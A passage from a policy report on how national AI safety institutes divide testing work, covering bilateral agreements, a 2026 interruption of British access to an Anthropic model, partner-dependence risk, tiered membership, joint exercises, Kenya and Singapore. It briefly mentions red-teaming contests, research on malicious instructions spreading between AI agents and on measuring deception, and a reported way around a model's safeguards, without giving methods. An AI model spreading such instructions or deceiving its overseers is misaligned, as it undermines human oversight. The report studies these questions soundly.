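Funding research is probably the easiest of these jobs for an institute that lacks skill in testing frontier models, because it can ask outside scientists to review applications. But the researchers it funds may still need powerful computers and access to closed models. A grant of C$100,000 can pay for a postdoctoral researcher more easily than for large experiments. The institute also needs someone who can judge whether a promising result would still hold for a more capable model.

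### Britain's agreements with Canada and Australia

Britain and Canada addressed the computing problem in their first agreement, in May 2024. The British institute agreed to share its priority access to a national computing facility for joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. The two countries also promised to make it easier for staff to spend time at each other's institutes. Both measures help combine Canadian researchers with British resources.

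The two countries renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, during Solomon's visit to London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The specific commitments in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) cover standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. Both countries are to take part in all three, rather than follow the announced split between Canadian research and British testing.

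The governments will work on standards compatible enough for each to recognize good security practices in the other country. They have yet to identify the priority areas for common international standards. They will share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Four of these five countries belong to the Network, so this route excludes the Network's other six members.

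The renewal contains no budget and does not mention shared computing. Its promise to explore staff exchanges is no stronger than the one from 2024. This may mean the first promise led to little, or that the institutes want to expand exchanges that already work. The number of people who have moved between the institutes would be better evidence of a working partnership than another promise.

So far, each country has also worked in the other's specialty. Britain pays for a large research fund, and Canada takes part in joint tests and is now spending more on cyber research. If they divided the work, Canadian researchers could, for example, develop a new way to measure deception, and British testers could try it on an unreleased model. This would work only if the British institute told the Canadians how the method performed, with the developer's permission.

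Australia signed an agreement with Britain on 25 May 2026. The two institutes aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, do joint research and support the Network's work, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement also makes staff exchanges possible. Australia has a similar agreement with Canada. None of these agreements requires the Australian institute to leave any kind of testing to its partners.

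The Australian institute received A$29.8 million over four years, an average of about A$7.5 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts the British institute's annual budget at A$120 million, about 16 times as much. It reports that the independent senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing why Australia was spending so much less than Britain and Canada. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute had a similar structure to its British and Canadian counterparts and would get stronger over time. Neither suggested that a small institute might choose different work. Budgets are easy to compare at a hearing, and the comparison pushes a minister to defend the institute as a smaller version of the British one.

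Australia's AI Safety Institute does intend to test advanced models itself. According to the internal papers, in-house testing was to begin by 30 April 2026. Charlton later said that the institute had started testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. The institute's *About us* page mentions agreements with leading AI developers. None of this shows how much the institute can do alone or whether it sees models before their release. But it has hired people who worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, so it does not have to learn everything from its partners.

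Two of its projects look more like niches. It is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, to study what happens when many AI agents interact. One agent's mistake or a malicious instruction might spread from agent to agent, even if each had passed its own safety test. CSIRO leads the other project, with help from the Australian institute and British partners, to study how people can supervise and check capable AI systems on a large scale. A team could start studying interactions between agents with several copies of an open-weight model, but would later need more capable models to find out whether they have the same problems.

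The proposed regulator could pull the institute back toward general testing, because it would rely on the institute for technical advice when deciding whether a developer had managed a serious risk. Australian staff could start with British methods, but they would have to explain the test themselves if a company challenged a penalty.

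## What does a member risk by relying on another country's tests?

The main objection to specialization is that a partner may stop sharing its results. *Safer together* suggested that institutes specialize, but it also warned that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could end their cooperation, with serious consequences in critical areas. A country that has closed its biology team can't reopen it as soon as a partner stops sharing, because it would first have to hire specialists, build tests and persuade developers to give it access, perhaps during a crisis.

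A partner can also keep sending results from tests designed around its own government's concerns rather than the recipient's. It chooses which models, languages and dangers to test and how bad a score must be before it issues a warning, and it may not explain these choices. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026, American groups from the left and right asked the Trump administration to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public. A country that relied on an American all-clear under this framework would not know what a model had to do to pass.

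A member without its own specialists may not notice such problems. Suppose a partner's report on biological risks covers four kinds of question one year and three the next, and the average score improves. A biologist would ask why the fourth kind was missing, but an official who saw only the average might conclude that the models had become safer.

Even careful, honest test results take experience to interpret. In December 2026, the British institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network that took five months to build. One took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so a real attack might be harder. But the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because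 it thought the models could do more than they had shown. A government has to weigh both points to judge the danger to its own networks.

### Britain's access to new models in 2026

In June 2026, the US imposed temporary export restrictions that in effect banned foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, from the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, reports that American authorities had found a way around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. A minister told the House of Lords that month that the British institute had tested Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the ban still applied to British users.

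In August, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which companies could get frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The Financial Times reported that the British Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

The interruption itself came in the following weeks:

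- **1 September:** Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.
- **Later in September:** Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the US did, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete added that the institute still saw other leading models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.
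- **24 September:** Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. It relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.
- **25 September:** A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. The British government's own statement said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US and the companies.
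- **11 October:** The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.
- **12 October:** Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was nevertheless very confident that testing would continue.
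- **1 December:** The institute published its results on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of the newer model from before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The December results are good evidence that early access to OpenAI's models has resumed. It is less clear whether access to Anthropic's models has. The Telegraph's account of the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

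British officials confirmed less than the newspapers reported. De Zoete's letter concerned one model. An unnamed official confirmed the White House's request, but ministers never said the institute had lost access more widely. Even in October, Narayan spoke of working with the US to "retain" access, according to NDTV Profit.

It is also unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted the decision. Some British officials suspected this early in September but had no confirmation. Their suspicion fits what the senior administration official later told Politico, that reviewing models in the US first is "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at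 about the time that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. American reviewers may have finished with OpenAI's model sooner.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption itself may have been longer or shorter. If the institute received Mythos 5.1 on the day of the Telegraph report, it had waited 40 days since the model's release.

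### Lost models and lost results

The interruption affected access to models. No institute refused to share its test results with another, so the case is only indirect evidence about specialization. Britain had not specialized, and its broad testing did not protect its access.

Members that rely on British tests would still lose results whenever Britain loses access to a model. Suppose Canada had closed its cyber team in 2025 and relied on the British one. It would have received no British report on Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, even though the two governments got on well enough to renew their partnership on 13 October.

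The American motive for the request could also apply to test results. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners got the models. A report on how a model breaks into common software would also help an attacker. A government might therefore repair its own computers before sending such a report to its allies, so a late report doesn't necessarily mean that a partner is hostile.

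Even a short delay can matter. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. At such times, every government wants its best specialists working on its own websites. By early December, separate AI-assisted attacks had also hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department. All three belong to members of the Network, so partners may well need one another's help when they have the least to spare.

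Britain got its access back through diplomacy. Narayan lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together. A smaller member with fewer contacts in Washington might have waited longer.

### When a partner changes its priorities

A member can also lose a partner's work when the partner's government changes its priorities. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept other subjects that the new name might seem to exclude. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

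Four months later, the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. American policy has kept changing. In May 2026, the government announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The halt to the institute's published assessments came a month later, so a partner that had planned its work around the May announcement would have had to change its plan almost at once.

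There is little sign that governments arranged for anyone to take over the work they dropped. In November 2025, Canada's CIFAR began funding a project on how AI systems treat dialects, and in 2026 NIST's consortium set up a task group on bias. These efforts cover part of the subject of bias, but neither seems to have started as a replacement for British work.

The joint testing exercises went better. When the American institute dropped out after the first one, Singapore took over most of the language testing. It could do so because the teams had worked on an open-weight model and shared their code and logs. Nobody could have taken over tests of an unreleased American model in the same way.

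Britain's priorities may change again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want its institute to give more support to private testing companies and to study neglected problems, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. They think it should concentrate on work where it adds unique value, and that it should not, for example, become a research funder. But the institute already leads the Alignment Project, which funds research and includes the Canadian institute as a partner. If it left research funding to others, Canada would have to find another partner or do more itself.

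### How likely a cutoff can be before specialization stops paying

A member can compare what it saves each year by specializing with what it would lose if it were cut off from its partner's results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it saves 3 units a year and would lose 20 in a cutoff. If *p* is the yearly chance of a cutoff, the average yearly loss is 20*p*. Specialization is worthwhile on average only if 20*p* is less than 3, which means *p* must be below 15%, or about one cutoff every seven years.

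The chance of a cutoff and the harm it would do are both hard to estimate. Britain had one reported interruption in its institute's first three years, but a single event is weak evidence of how often to expect another. The harm depends on the cutoff's length and timing. If a whole year without results does 20 units of harm, and the harm grows evenly with time, 17 days would do about 0.9 units, which a member could easily bear. But the harm would be much greater if a developer released the year's most dangerous model during those 17 days. The September gap coincided with an important release, since Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity.

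Access to results may also depend on more than one government. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the US will keep models from Britain, and an independent 10% chance that Britain will stop sharing its findings with a smaller member. The chance that at least one happens in a given year is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Either risk alone is below the 15% threshold, but the combined risk is above it.

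### Would parity be safer?

Parity would not solve this problem for most members, because they do not host the companies that build the leading models. In 2024, the US and China released 73 cutting-edge models and the rest of the world 13, according to *Capability club*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. A government that copied the British institute would gain skilled staff, but it would still need a foreign company to let it see a new model and a foreign government not to object.

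This is a strong reply to the sovereignty objection, especially for members that developers don't admit as testers. Such a member gives up no early access by relying on Britain, because it had none. If British results stop arriving, it knows roughly as much about unreleased models as if it had never specialized. But it has lost the staff it let go, and with them the ability to test anything else.

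That ability is useful because a member with its own testers has options that no partner controls. It can examine open-weight models on the day they come out. It can also buy access to closed models once they go on general sale, although safeguards may hide some of what those models can do. Members outside the US could not have bought access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer it there. But recent open models were only months behind closed ones, so an institute with its own testers could still have learned a good deal about that level of capability, somewhat later, by testing open models.

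### Core capacity and second providers

A member can specialize and still keep some skill in the work it leaves to others. For each critical subject, it might employ two or three people who rerun a sample of the partner's tests on open-weight models, read the logs and ask why a test has disappeared. If the partner cut off access, they could train new colleagues and would know which tests to rebuild first. They would also help against the less visible risks, because they could tell when the partner's priorities had shaped a result.

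Suppose core capacity costs 1 unit a year and reduces the cost of a cutoff from 20 units to 8. The member now saves 2 units a year, and specialization is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of a cutoff is below 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Keeping core capacity means the member saves a little less in years without a cutoff but can accept a higher risk of one.

The member could instead get results on the same subject from two providers, which would also help it catch errors. Suppose this too costs 1 unit a year, and each provider has a 20% chance of cutting the member off. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 4%. But if half of each provider's risk comes from a single event that would cut off both, such as a White House decision about American models, the chance is about 11%.

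| Arrangement | Yearly saving | Chance of losing all results | Cost of losing them | Average yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 3 | 20% | 20 | −1.0 |
| One provider and core capacity | 2 | 20% | 8 | +0.4 |
| Two independent providers | 2 | 4% | 20 | +1.2 |
| Two providers with a shared risk | 2 | 11% | 20 | −0.2 |

In this example, using two providers is the best arrangement if their risks are independent, but worse than core capacity if they aren't. The British and American institutes are the obvious pair for cyber tests, but both test models from the same few American companies, and the White House can influence access to those models. A member might be safer with Britain and a second provider that works on open-weight models. If Britain lost its access, the member would still receive some results, though for less capable models.

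A very small office could maintain core capacity in only a few subjects, and would have to choose those in which losing access to another country's tests would hurt most. Its testers would also need regular practice, because someone who last ran a biology test three years ago would be of little use in a crisis.

### Pooling resources among middle powers

ECFR discusses the risk of dependence for countries that want to use AI rather than test it. It says a close relationship with the US or China could give these countries access to the best models, but warns that the stronger country might use their dependence to coerce them. It says the US has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

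It therefore proposes a club of middle powers that would share the cost of developing advanced AI. Its examples are the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, all members of the Network except India. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in supercomputer sites with up to 100,000 advanced chips. It would open these to partners that paid a reasonable share and offered their own computers in return.

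This is a plan for building AI, and ECFR thinks cooperation on governance should come later because most middle powers care more about innovation. Parts of the plan could still help their institutes. Shared computing power would let a small institute run expensive tests on open-weight models, and the club could guarantee its members' institutes access to any model it built. But neither would give them access to an unreleased American model.

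Reducing dependence on foreign technology also costs much more than testing it. Britain is investing £1.6 billion in its own AI companies and hardware, about 24 times its institute's annual budget. Few other members could spend that much alone, which is the best argument for pooling resources.

Middle powers could also bargain for access together. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI pact at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. A person familiar with the plans told Politico that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. But the pact would need American and Chinese consent, and few people know what form it will take. If it guaranteed access for testers from several countries, it could reduce the risk for everyone who uses their results.

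Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain could also pass a law compelling companies to share their models. The law could, for example, make testing a condition of sale in Britain. That might make a reluctant company comply, but if the US government forbade the company to share its model, the company would probably stop selling it in Britain.

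## Would niches reduce smaller members to auxiliaries?

A member can get a bad deal even if it always receives its partners' results. Suppose Kenya translates every test into Swahili while Britain and Singapore choose which risks to test, run the models and write the conclusions. Kenya would then be an auxiliary, a member that supplies labor, data or local knowledge but has little say over priorities and little access to results. If Kenyans worried about a danger that nobody in London or Singapore had considered, they would have no way to get it tested.

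Outsiders can partly check for this by asking four questions about a member:

- **Agenda:** Does it help choose the risks, the models and the scoring rules?
- **Results:** Does it see the full results, including the logs?
- **Credit:** Do its staff appear as authors, and for what work?
- **Skills:** Can its staff do more after an exercise than before it?

### A plan for voting and non-voting members

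Adan and colleagues, who proposed working groups in 2024, also proposed dividing the Network's members into tiers.

| Tier | Who would belong | Decisions | Working groups | Shared resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or similar body | Vote | Lead them | All |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety has barely begun | Watch and contribute, without a vote | Take part | Some |
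| Observer | Other countries, international organizations, universities and companies | No formal role | Join specific groups or projects | Some |

They also wanted a small secretariat to organize meetings and pass on information. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would hold permanent seats. One to three other core members would join them for limited periods.

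Their reasons were expertise, speed and security. Newer members might know less about AI safety, and a larger group might struggle to agree on anything ambitious. Core members would need strong cybersecurity because they would see everything the Network shared, and a leak of technical details could help others build dangerous systems. The permanent seats would also have changed little at first, because the British and American institutes already did most of the organizing.

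Security is a good reason to restrict access to sensitive information, but a weak one for restricting votes. A country with poor cybersecurity should not hold the details of an unreleased model, but it could still help decide whether the next exercise should cover fraud or hacking, because that decision requires no secret information. The plan ties access and voting to the same tier, so a country that fails the security test also loses its vote.

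The mission statement did not adopt these tiers, but the two countries that would likely have held permanent seats still got the leading posts. The US was the Network's first chair, according to the Kenya News Agency, and Britain became coordinator in 2025.

Permanent seats would have become a poor match for members' contributions. The US stayed out of the third joint testing exercise, while Singapore helped lead all three. Under the plan, the US would still have its seat, and Singapore might be waiting for its turn in a rotating one. Adan and colleagues expected more seats to rotate as other institutes matured, but did not say when a permanent member should lose its seat.

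### How a niche could keep a member junior

A country might join as an associate with three staff and agree to review answers in its own language. Only core members lead working groups, so other countries would decide which models and risks to examine next. After a few years, its staff would be excellent reviewers but would never have run a model.

To become a core member, the country needs an established institute with enough money and staff. Its finance ministry refuses to fund a broader institute because partners already cover hacking and biological risks. The institute therefore remains too narrow to be promoted, and it cannot lead the work that would broaden it until it is promoted.

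Niches and tiers together hold a smaller member back more than either would alone. A niche can limit a member even without tiers, but no rule then stops it from leading. With tiers but no niches, an associate could move between working groups and learn several kinds of testing. The plan also has no procedure for associates to move up to core membership. One remedy would be to count leadership within a niche toward core membership, so that a country could qualify by running a whole exercise in its own language.

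### Who ran the models

Sumaya Nur Adan, who was first author on the tier plan, later led *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who holds authority in shared testing. The study separates authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, funding and access to the model. It also distinguishes setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm, from writing tasks under someone else's rules. A member can gain one kind of authority without the others.

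They recorded what each member did in the three joint exercises. The table counts only exercises in which a member had a recorded role:

| Members | Led the exercise | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | None | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | None | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
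| South Korea | None | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| European Union | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

The report on the first exercise names only its three leads, so the other seven members could have a recorded role in at most two of the three exercises. Japan's count may be too low, because the Australian government also lists Japan as a lead of the third exercise.

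The leads also ran models in every exercise. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no recorded model runs. Canada is a rich country with well-known AI researchers, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred to leave that work to Singapore. The study acknowledges that documents cannot show whether a member chose its role, and that a report may leave out some of what smaller members did.

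They also point out that the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, whose speakers had little control over the tests. No Indian institution took part. But leading an exercise doesn't guarantee that the tools work in the leader's own language. Japan co-led the second exercise, yet the automated judge there disagreed with human reviewers most often about Japanese answers.

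### Kenya and South Korea

Kenya and South Korea both began by reviewing answers in their own languages, and neither has led an exercise. The table compares them on the four questions.

| Question | Kenya | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise | Designed variations on the third exercise's tests |
| Results | Reviewed Swahili answers from Singapore's runs and helped analyze hacking logs | Reviewed Korean answers, helped analyze hacking logs and had results from its own runs |
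| Credit | Four named contributors and a Swahili chapter in each of the last two reports | Seven named contributors and a Korean chapter in each |
| Skills | Moved from reviewing answers to writing tasks | Moved from reviewing answers to running models |

Kenya's influence on the agenda grew between the two exercises. Its tasks added phishing and impersonation scams to the third exercise, and France was the only other non-lead member to contribute new tasks. Still, Kenya wrote only ten of the 156 tasks, and Singapore provided the scoring guide for all of them. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that members chose fraud and data leaks because of published research and real cases. They do not name the members who proposed these subjects, so Kenya may have had more influence than the report shows.

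Adan and colleagues (2026) found no document that gives Kenya the right to rerun the tests or keep using the tools. This may matter less than it seems, because the prompts from the second exercise are public and Moonshot, the software that Singapore used, is open source, as Vij and colleagues note. Kenya could run the Swahili prompts on an open-weight model without anyone's permission if it had the computing power and staff who knew how.

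The contributor lists show the same four people working on both exercises for Kenya and the same seven for South Korea. This is slight evidence that both countries kept the skills their staff had gained, which would be less likely if they had hired temporary translators for each exercise.

It is less clear where this experience will stay in Kenya's case. The third report credits the Swahili chapter to "Kenya AISI". But Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a month after that exercise began, that no African country had a dedicated institute. One of the four Kenyan contributors, whose listed affiliation is the AI Action Lab, co-authored their paper. The 2026 study, however, describes a Kenyan institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no computing power of its own. Kenya may have set up the institute in the meantime, or the two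 groups may mean different things by "institute".

Kenya has a seat in the network, but its attendance does not show how much influence it has. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, led the delegation to San Francisco in 2024, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. An envoy can argue for Kenya's priorities, but learning to run a test requires technical staff. The reports on the exercises list contributors but not who attended the planning meetings where members presumably chose the subjects. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, Singapore, Canada and France published papers of their own, but Kenya and South Korea did not.

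Since the exercises, South Korea has worked with Singapore to test AI agents on 12 realistic tasks, such as customer service, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026). The two countries found that an agent could finish its job correctly and still mishandle private data. This partnership gives South Korea a much larger share of the work than reviewing answers did.

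Kenya would need steadier funding to follow the same path. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most of the money for AI research there comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. In June 2026, the Kenyan cabinet set up a standing committee on AI, partly to make the country a regional leader, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee could make the case for a testing team, but it must also consider jobs, public services and economic growth.

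### How much independence costs

A testing team might be cheaper than the comparison with Britain suggests. The 2026 study also covers twelve African evaluation projects and rates only two as highly independent. In one, South African universities tested language models on tweets in five languages, using their own computers, some paid cloud services and no outside funding. In the other, the Ugandan organization Sunbird AI studied speech recognition using about 20 hours on advanced chips.

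African teams that designed their own tests but depended on other organizations' computing or model access were, at best, partly independent. Free credits from a technology company can expire, and the company may not renew them. The link between resources and independence is partly circular, because the study counts the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few to establish a general rule.

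In another of the twelve projects, researchers in Barcelona tested a model for reading fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans but had no recorded part in the design or analysis. The whole study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so to take a larger part, the hospitals would have needed trained analysts and a say in the study more than expensive hardware.

These projects suggest that Kenya could afford to run some of its own Swahili tests. However, they used smaller models than the ones that worry governments most, and testing a leading AI agent would cost more.

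### What people outside the leading institutes want

Segun and colleagues, a group of researchers and practitioners from Africa, call for a local focus, with tests in more than 25 African languages and systems that give early warning of fake content and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. They also want an African institute with access to advanced computing, so that it can evaluate frontier models itself. Because they want both a niche and core capacity, they would probably object to a role that consisted of translating other people's tests.

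Few African countries could start such an institute alone. In an index of responsible AI, 30 of 41 African countries showed no activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya was the only one with evidence of government policies, government action and work by other groups. A shared institute would spread the cost, but its members would have to agree on whose languages and risks came first.

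Kenyan officials have talked more about being a member of the Network than about having a particular role in it. Thigo said in 2024 that the Network would help countries avoid fragmented governance. In The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, he described Kenya as moving "from being merely a user to a creator of technology". An article in InterMedia, a policy journal, counts Kenya's place in the Network among its diplomatic successes. A government that sees membership this way may accept a modest technical role for a while, but a non-voting tier would take away much of what it joined for.

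Chaudhuri's essay on India also favored a local focus. Skeptics there suspected that the institute was a Western idea, so a specialty the government chose for domestic reasons would be easier to defend than one other countries assigned to it.

Latin America has no member, so even an associate's role would give Brazil or Chile more influence in the Network than they have now. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) suggests instead linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 researchers come from different regions, so that more countries help define what evaluators measure.

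African testers have already produced a large set of tests outside the Network. In March 2026, the mobile industry association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi invited people across the continent to make language models misbehave. Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) reports that 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, which the organizers reduced to 4,216 validated tests. About a third of these, or roughly 1,400, are in Swahili, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Kenya could build on these tests to lead a Swahili exercise. But the tests are public, so other members can use them without asking Kenya, which weakens its bargaining position.

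### When Indonesia stopped sharing flu viruses

Indonesia once faced a similar problem in public health, but with a much stronger bargaining position. For decades, national laboratories had sent flu samples free of charge to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's specialist laboratories studied them and passed suitable viruses to vaccine makers. Indonesia had many of the world's human cases of H5N1 bird flu, so its samples were especially valuable.

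Around the start of 2007, Indonesia largely stopped sharing virus samples after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. If a pandemic broke out, rich countries could buy most of the supply, and Indonesia had no assured access to vaccines made with its own samples. Indonesian scientists also objected to how results and credit were handled, complaining that foreign researchers had presented findings from the samples without proper consent.

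After four years of negotiations, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and gave the countries that supply them several things:

- **Vaccines and medicines:** Vaccine makers that receive the viruses sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. They can, for example, donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine production or reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices.
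- **Money:** Companies that use the laboratory network together pay half of its running costs, originally about $28 million a year. WHO spends the money on preparing for and responding to pandemics.
- **Credit:** Laboratories that receive samples must try to involve the scientists who supplied them in research and publications, and must acknowledge their work.
- **Tracking:** Countries can follow where their samples go.

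WHO distributes the vaccine donated under the framework according to risk and need, so Indonesia is not promised a dose for every sample, and a country that supplied nothing may receive more than one that supplied a lot. The framework benefits suppliers by placing obligations on the laboratories and companies that benefited from their work.

The Network could copy the rules on credit and tracking fairly easily. For example, members could promise everyone who reviews answers the full logs and a chance to comment on the conclusions. The Network could be more generous than WHO, because members can easily copy test reports, whereas vaccine doses run out. Members would still have to hold back some details of hacking or biological tests.

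But Kenya could not put the same pressure on its partners. Only countries with H5N1 outbreaks could supply fresh samples, while Swahili speakers live in many countries, including some that could set up their own review teams. Missing virus samples also endangered people everywhere, but if Kenya withheld its reviews, it would mainly harm people who use AI in Swahili.

Vaccine makers had a reason to sign WHO's contracts because they needed the viruses, but an AI developer can release a model without the Network's Swahili tests, and no contract between governments would bind it. A small member would therefore do better to negotiate its terms before an exercise begins, while the leads still need its reviewers.

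### How Singapore gained influence

Supporters of specialization can reply that a niche gives a small member more influence than general work does. An institute with ten staff covering ten subjects is unlikely to lead on any of them. If all ten staff worked on one subject, the largest institutes might ask them for advice.

Singapore is the best example. Around the time of the first joint exercise, its media and technology agency, IMDA, launched a contest in which participants from nine Asian countries tested AI models for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. Singapore then led the Network's language tests and, in the third exercise, the tests on fraud and data leaks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round of the contest, on data leaks, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries and observers from the Network and a Southeast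 Asian working group on AI governance.

Subjects that interest Singapore at home have repeatedly appeared on the Network's agenda. Singapore may have put them there, or adopted subjects that all members already considered important. Either way, it wrote the scoring guides, so it helped decide what counted as a safe answer in languages that few of its staff speak.

Unlike Kenya, it also had a well-funded institute that was already running in 2024. It kept doing general testing alongside its niche, taking part in tests of mathematics and helping analyze hacking results. Its success is therefore better evidence for leading in one area while keeping broad skills than for the strong form of specialization.

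Canada's experience suggests that a member's subject matters less than the kind of work it does. In the second exercise, Canada translated prompts, reviewed answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, but it still has no recorded leadership role or model runs. Singapore also worked on languages, but it ran the models, provided the software and led the analysis.

Even Singapore's influence has limits, since leading these exercises is not known to have given it early access to unreleased models. That access depends on developers and, as Britain discovered, on the US government. Singapore's contest also raises the same four questions for its neighbors. Testers from other Asian countries contribute their languages and local knowledge, but a Singaporean agency chooses the subject. The contest will have helped these countries build skills if they later run their own rounds, but Singapore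 too will have auxiliaries if they only send participants each year.

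## Who should assign the niches, and under what rules?

In 2026, members divided a small job among themselves without a rule for doing so. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed five questions that members and companies had not settled. By July, Singapore's AI Safety Institute had written about one of them in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), and Canada, France and the EU's AI Office had also written papers. None of the four papers focused on the question of how flexible a template for test reports should be, and Canada's gave it only a couple of sentences.

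A missing paper about templates would matter little, but it would be dangerous if none of the ten members chose to work on tests for biological weapons.

### Three ways to hand out the work

Members could choose their own niches, let a coordinator assign them, or form groups around projects.

| Method | Who decides | Tasks nobody wants | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members choose | Each government | Nobody does them unless someone volunteers or pays | At any time, perhaps without warning |
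| A coordinator assigns | The coordinator, with powers the members give it | The coordinator gives them to someone, perhaps in turns | With the coordinator's consent, once a successor is ready |
| Project groups | The members that join | No group forms | When the project ends |

Letting each institute choose its own niche fits how the Network already works. CSIS found in 2024 that members led the Network jointly by default and decided by consensus or by opting in, so no member could force a task on another. A niche that a government picked for its own reasons is also more likely to survive the next budget. But governments tend to want the same subjects. Canada is already spending more on cyber research, although its British partner is strongest there.

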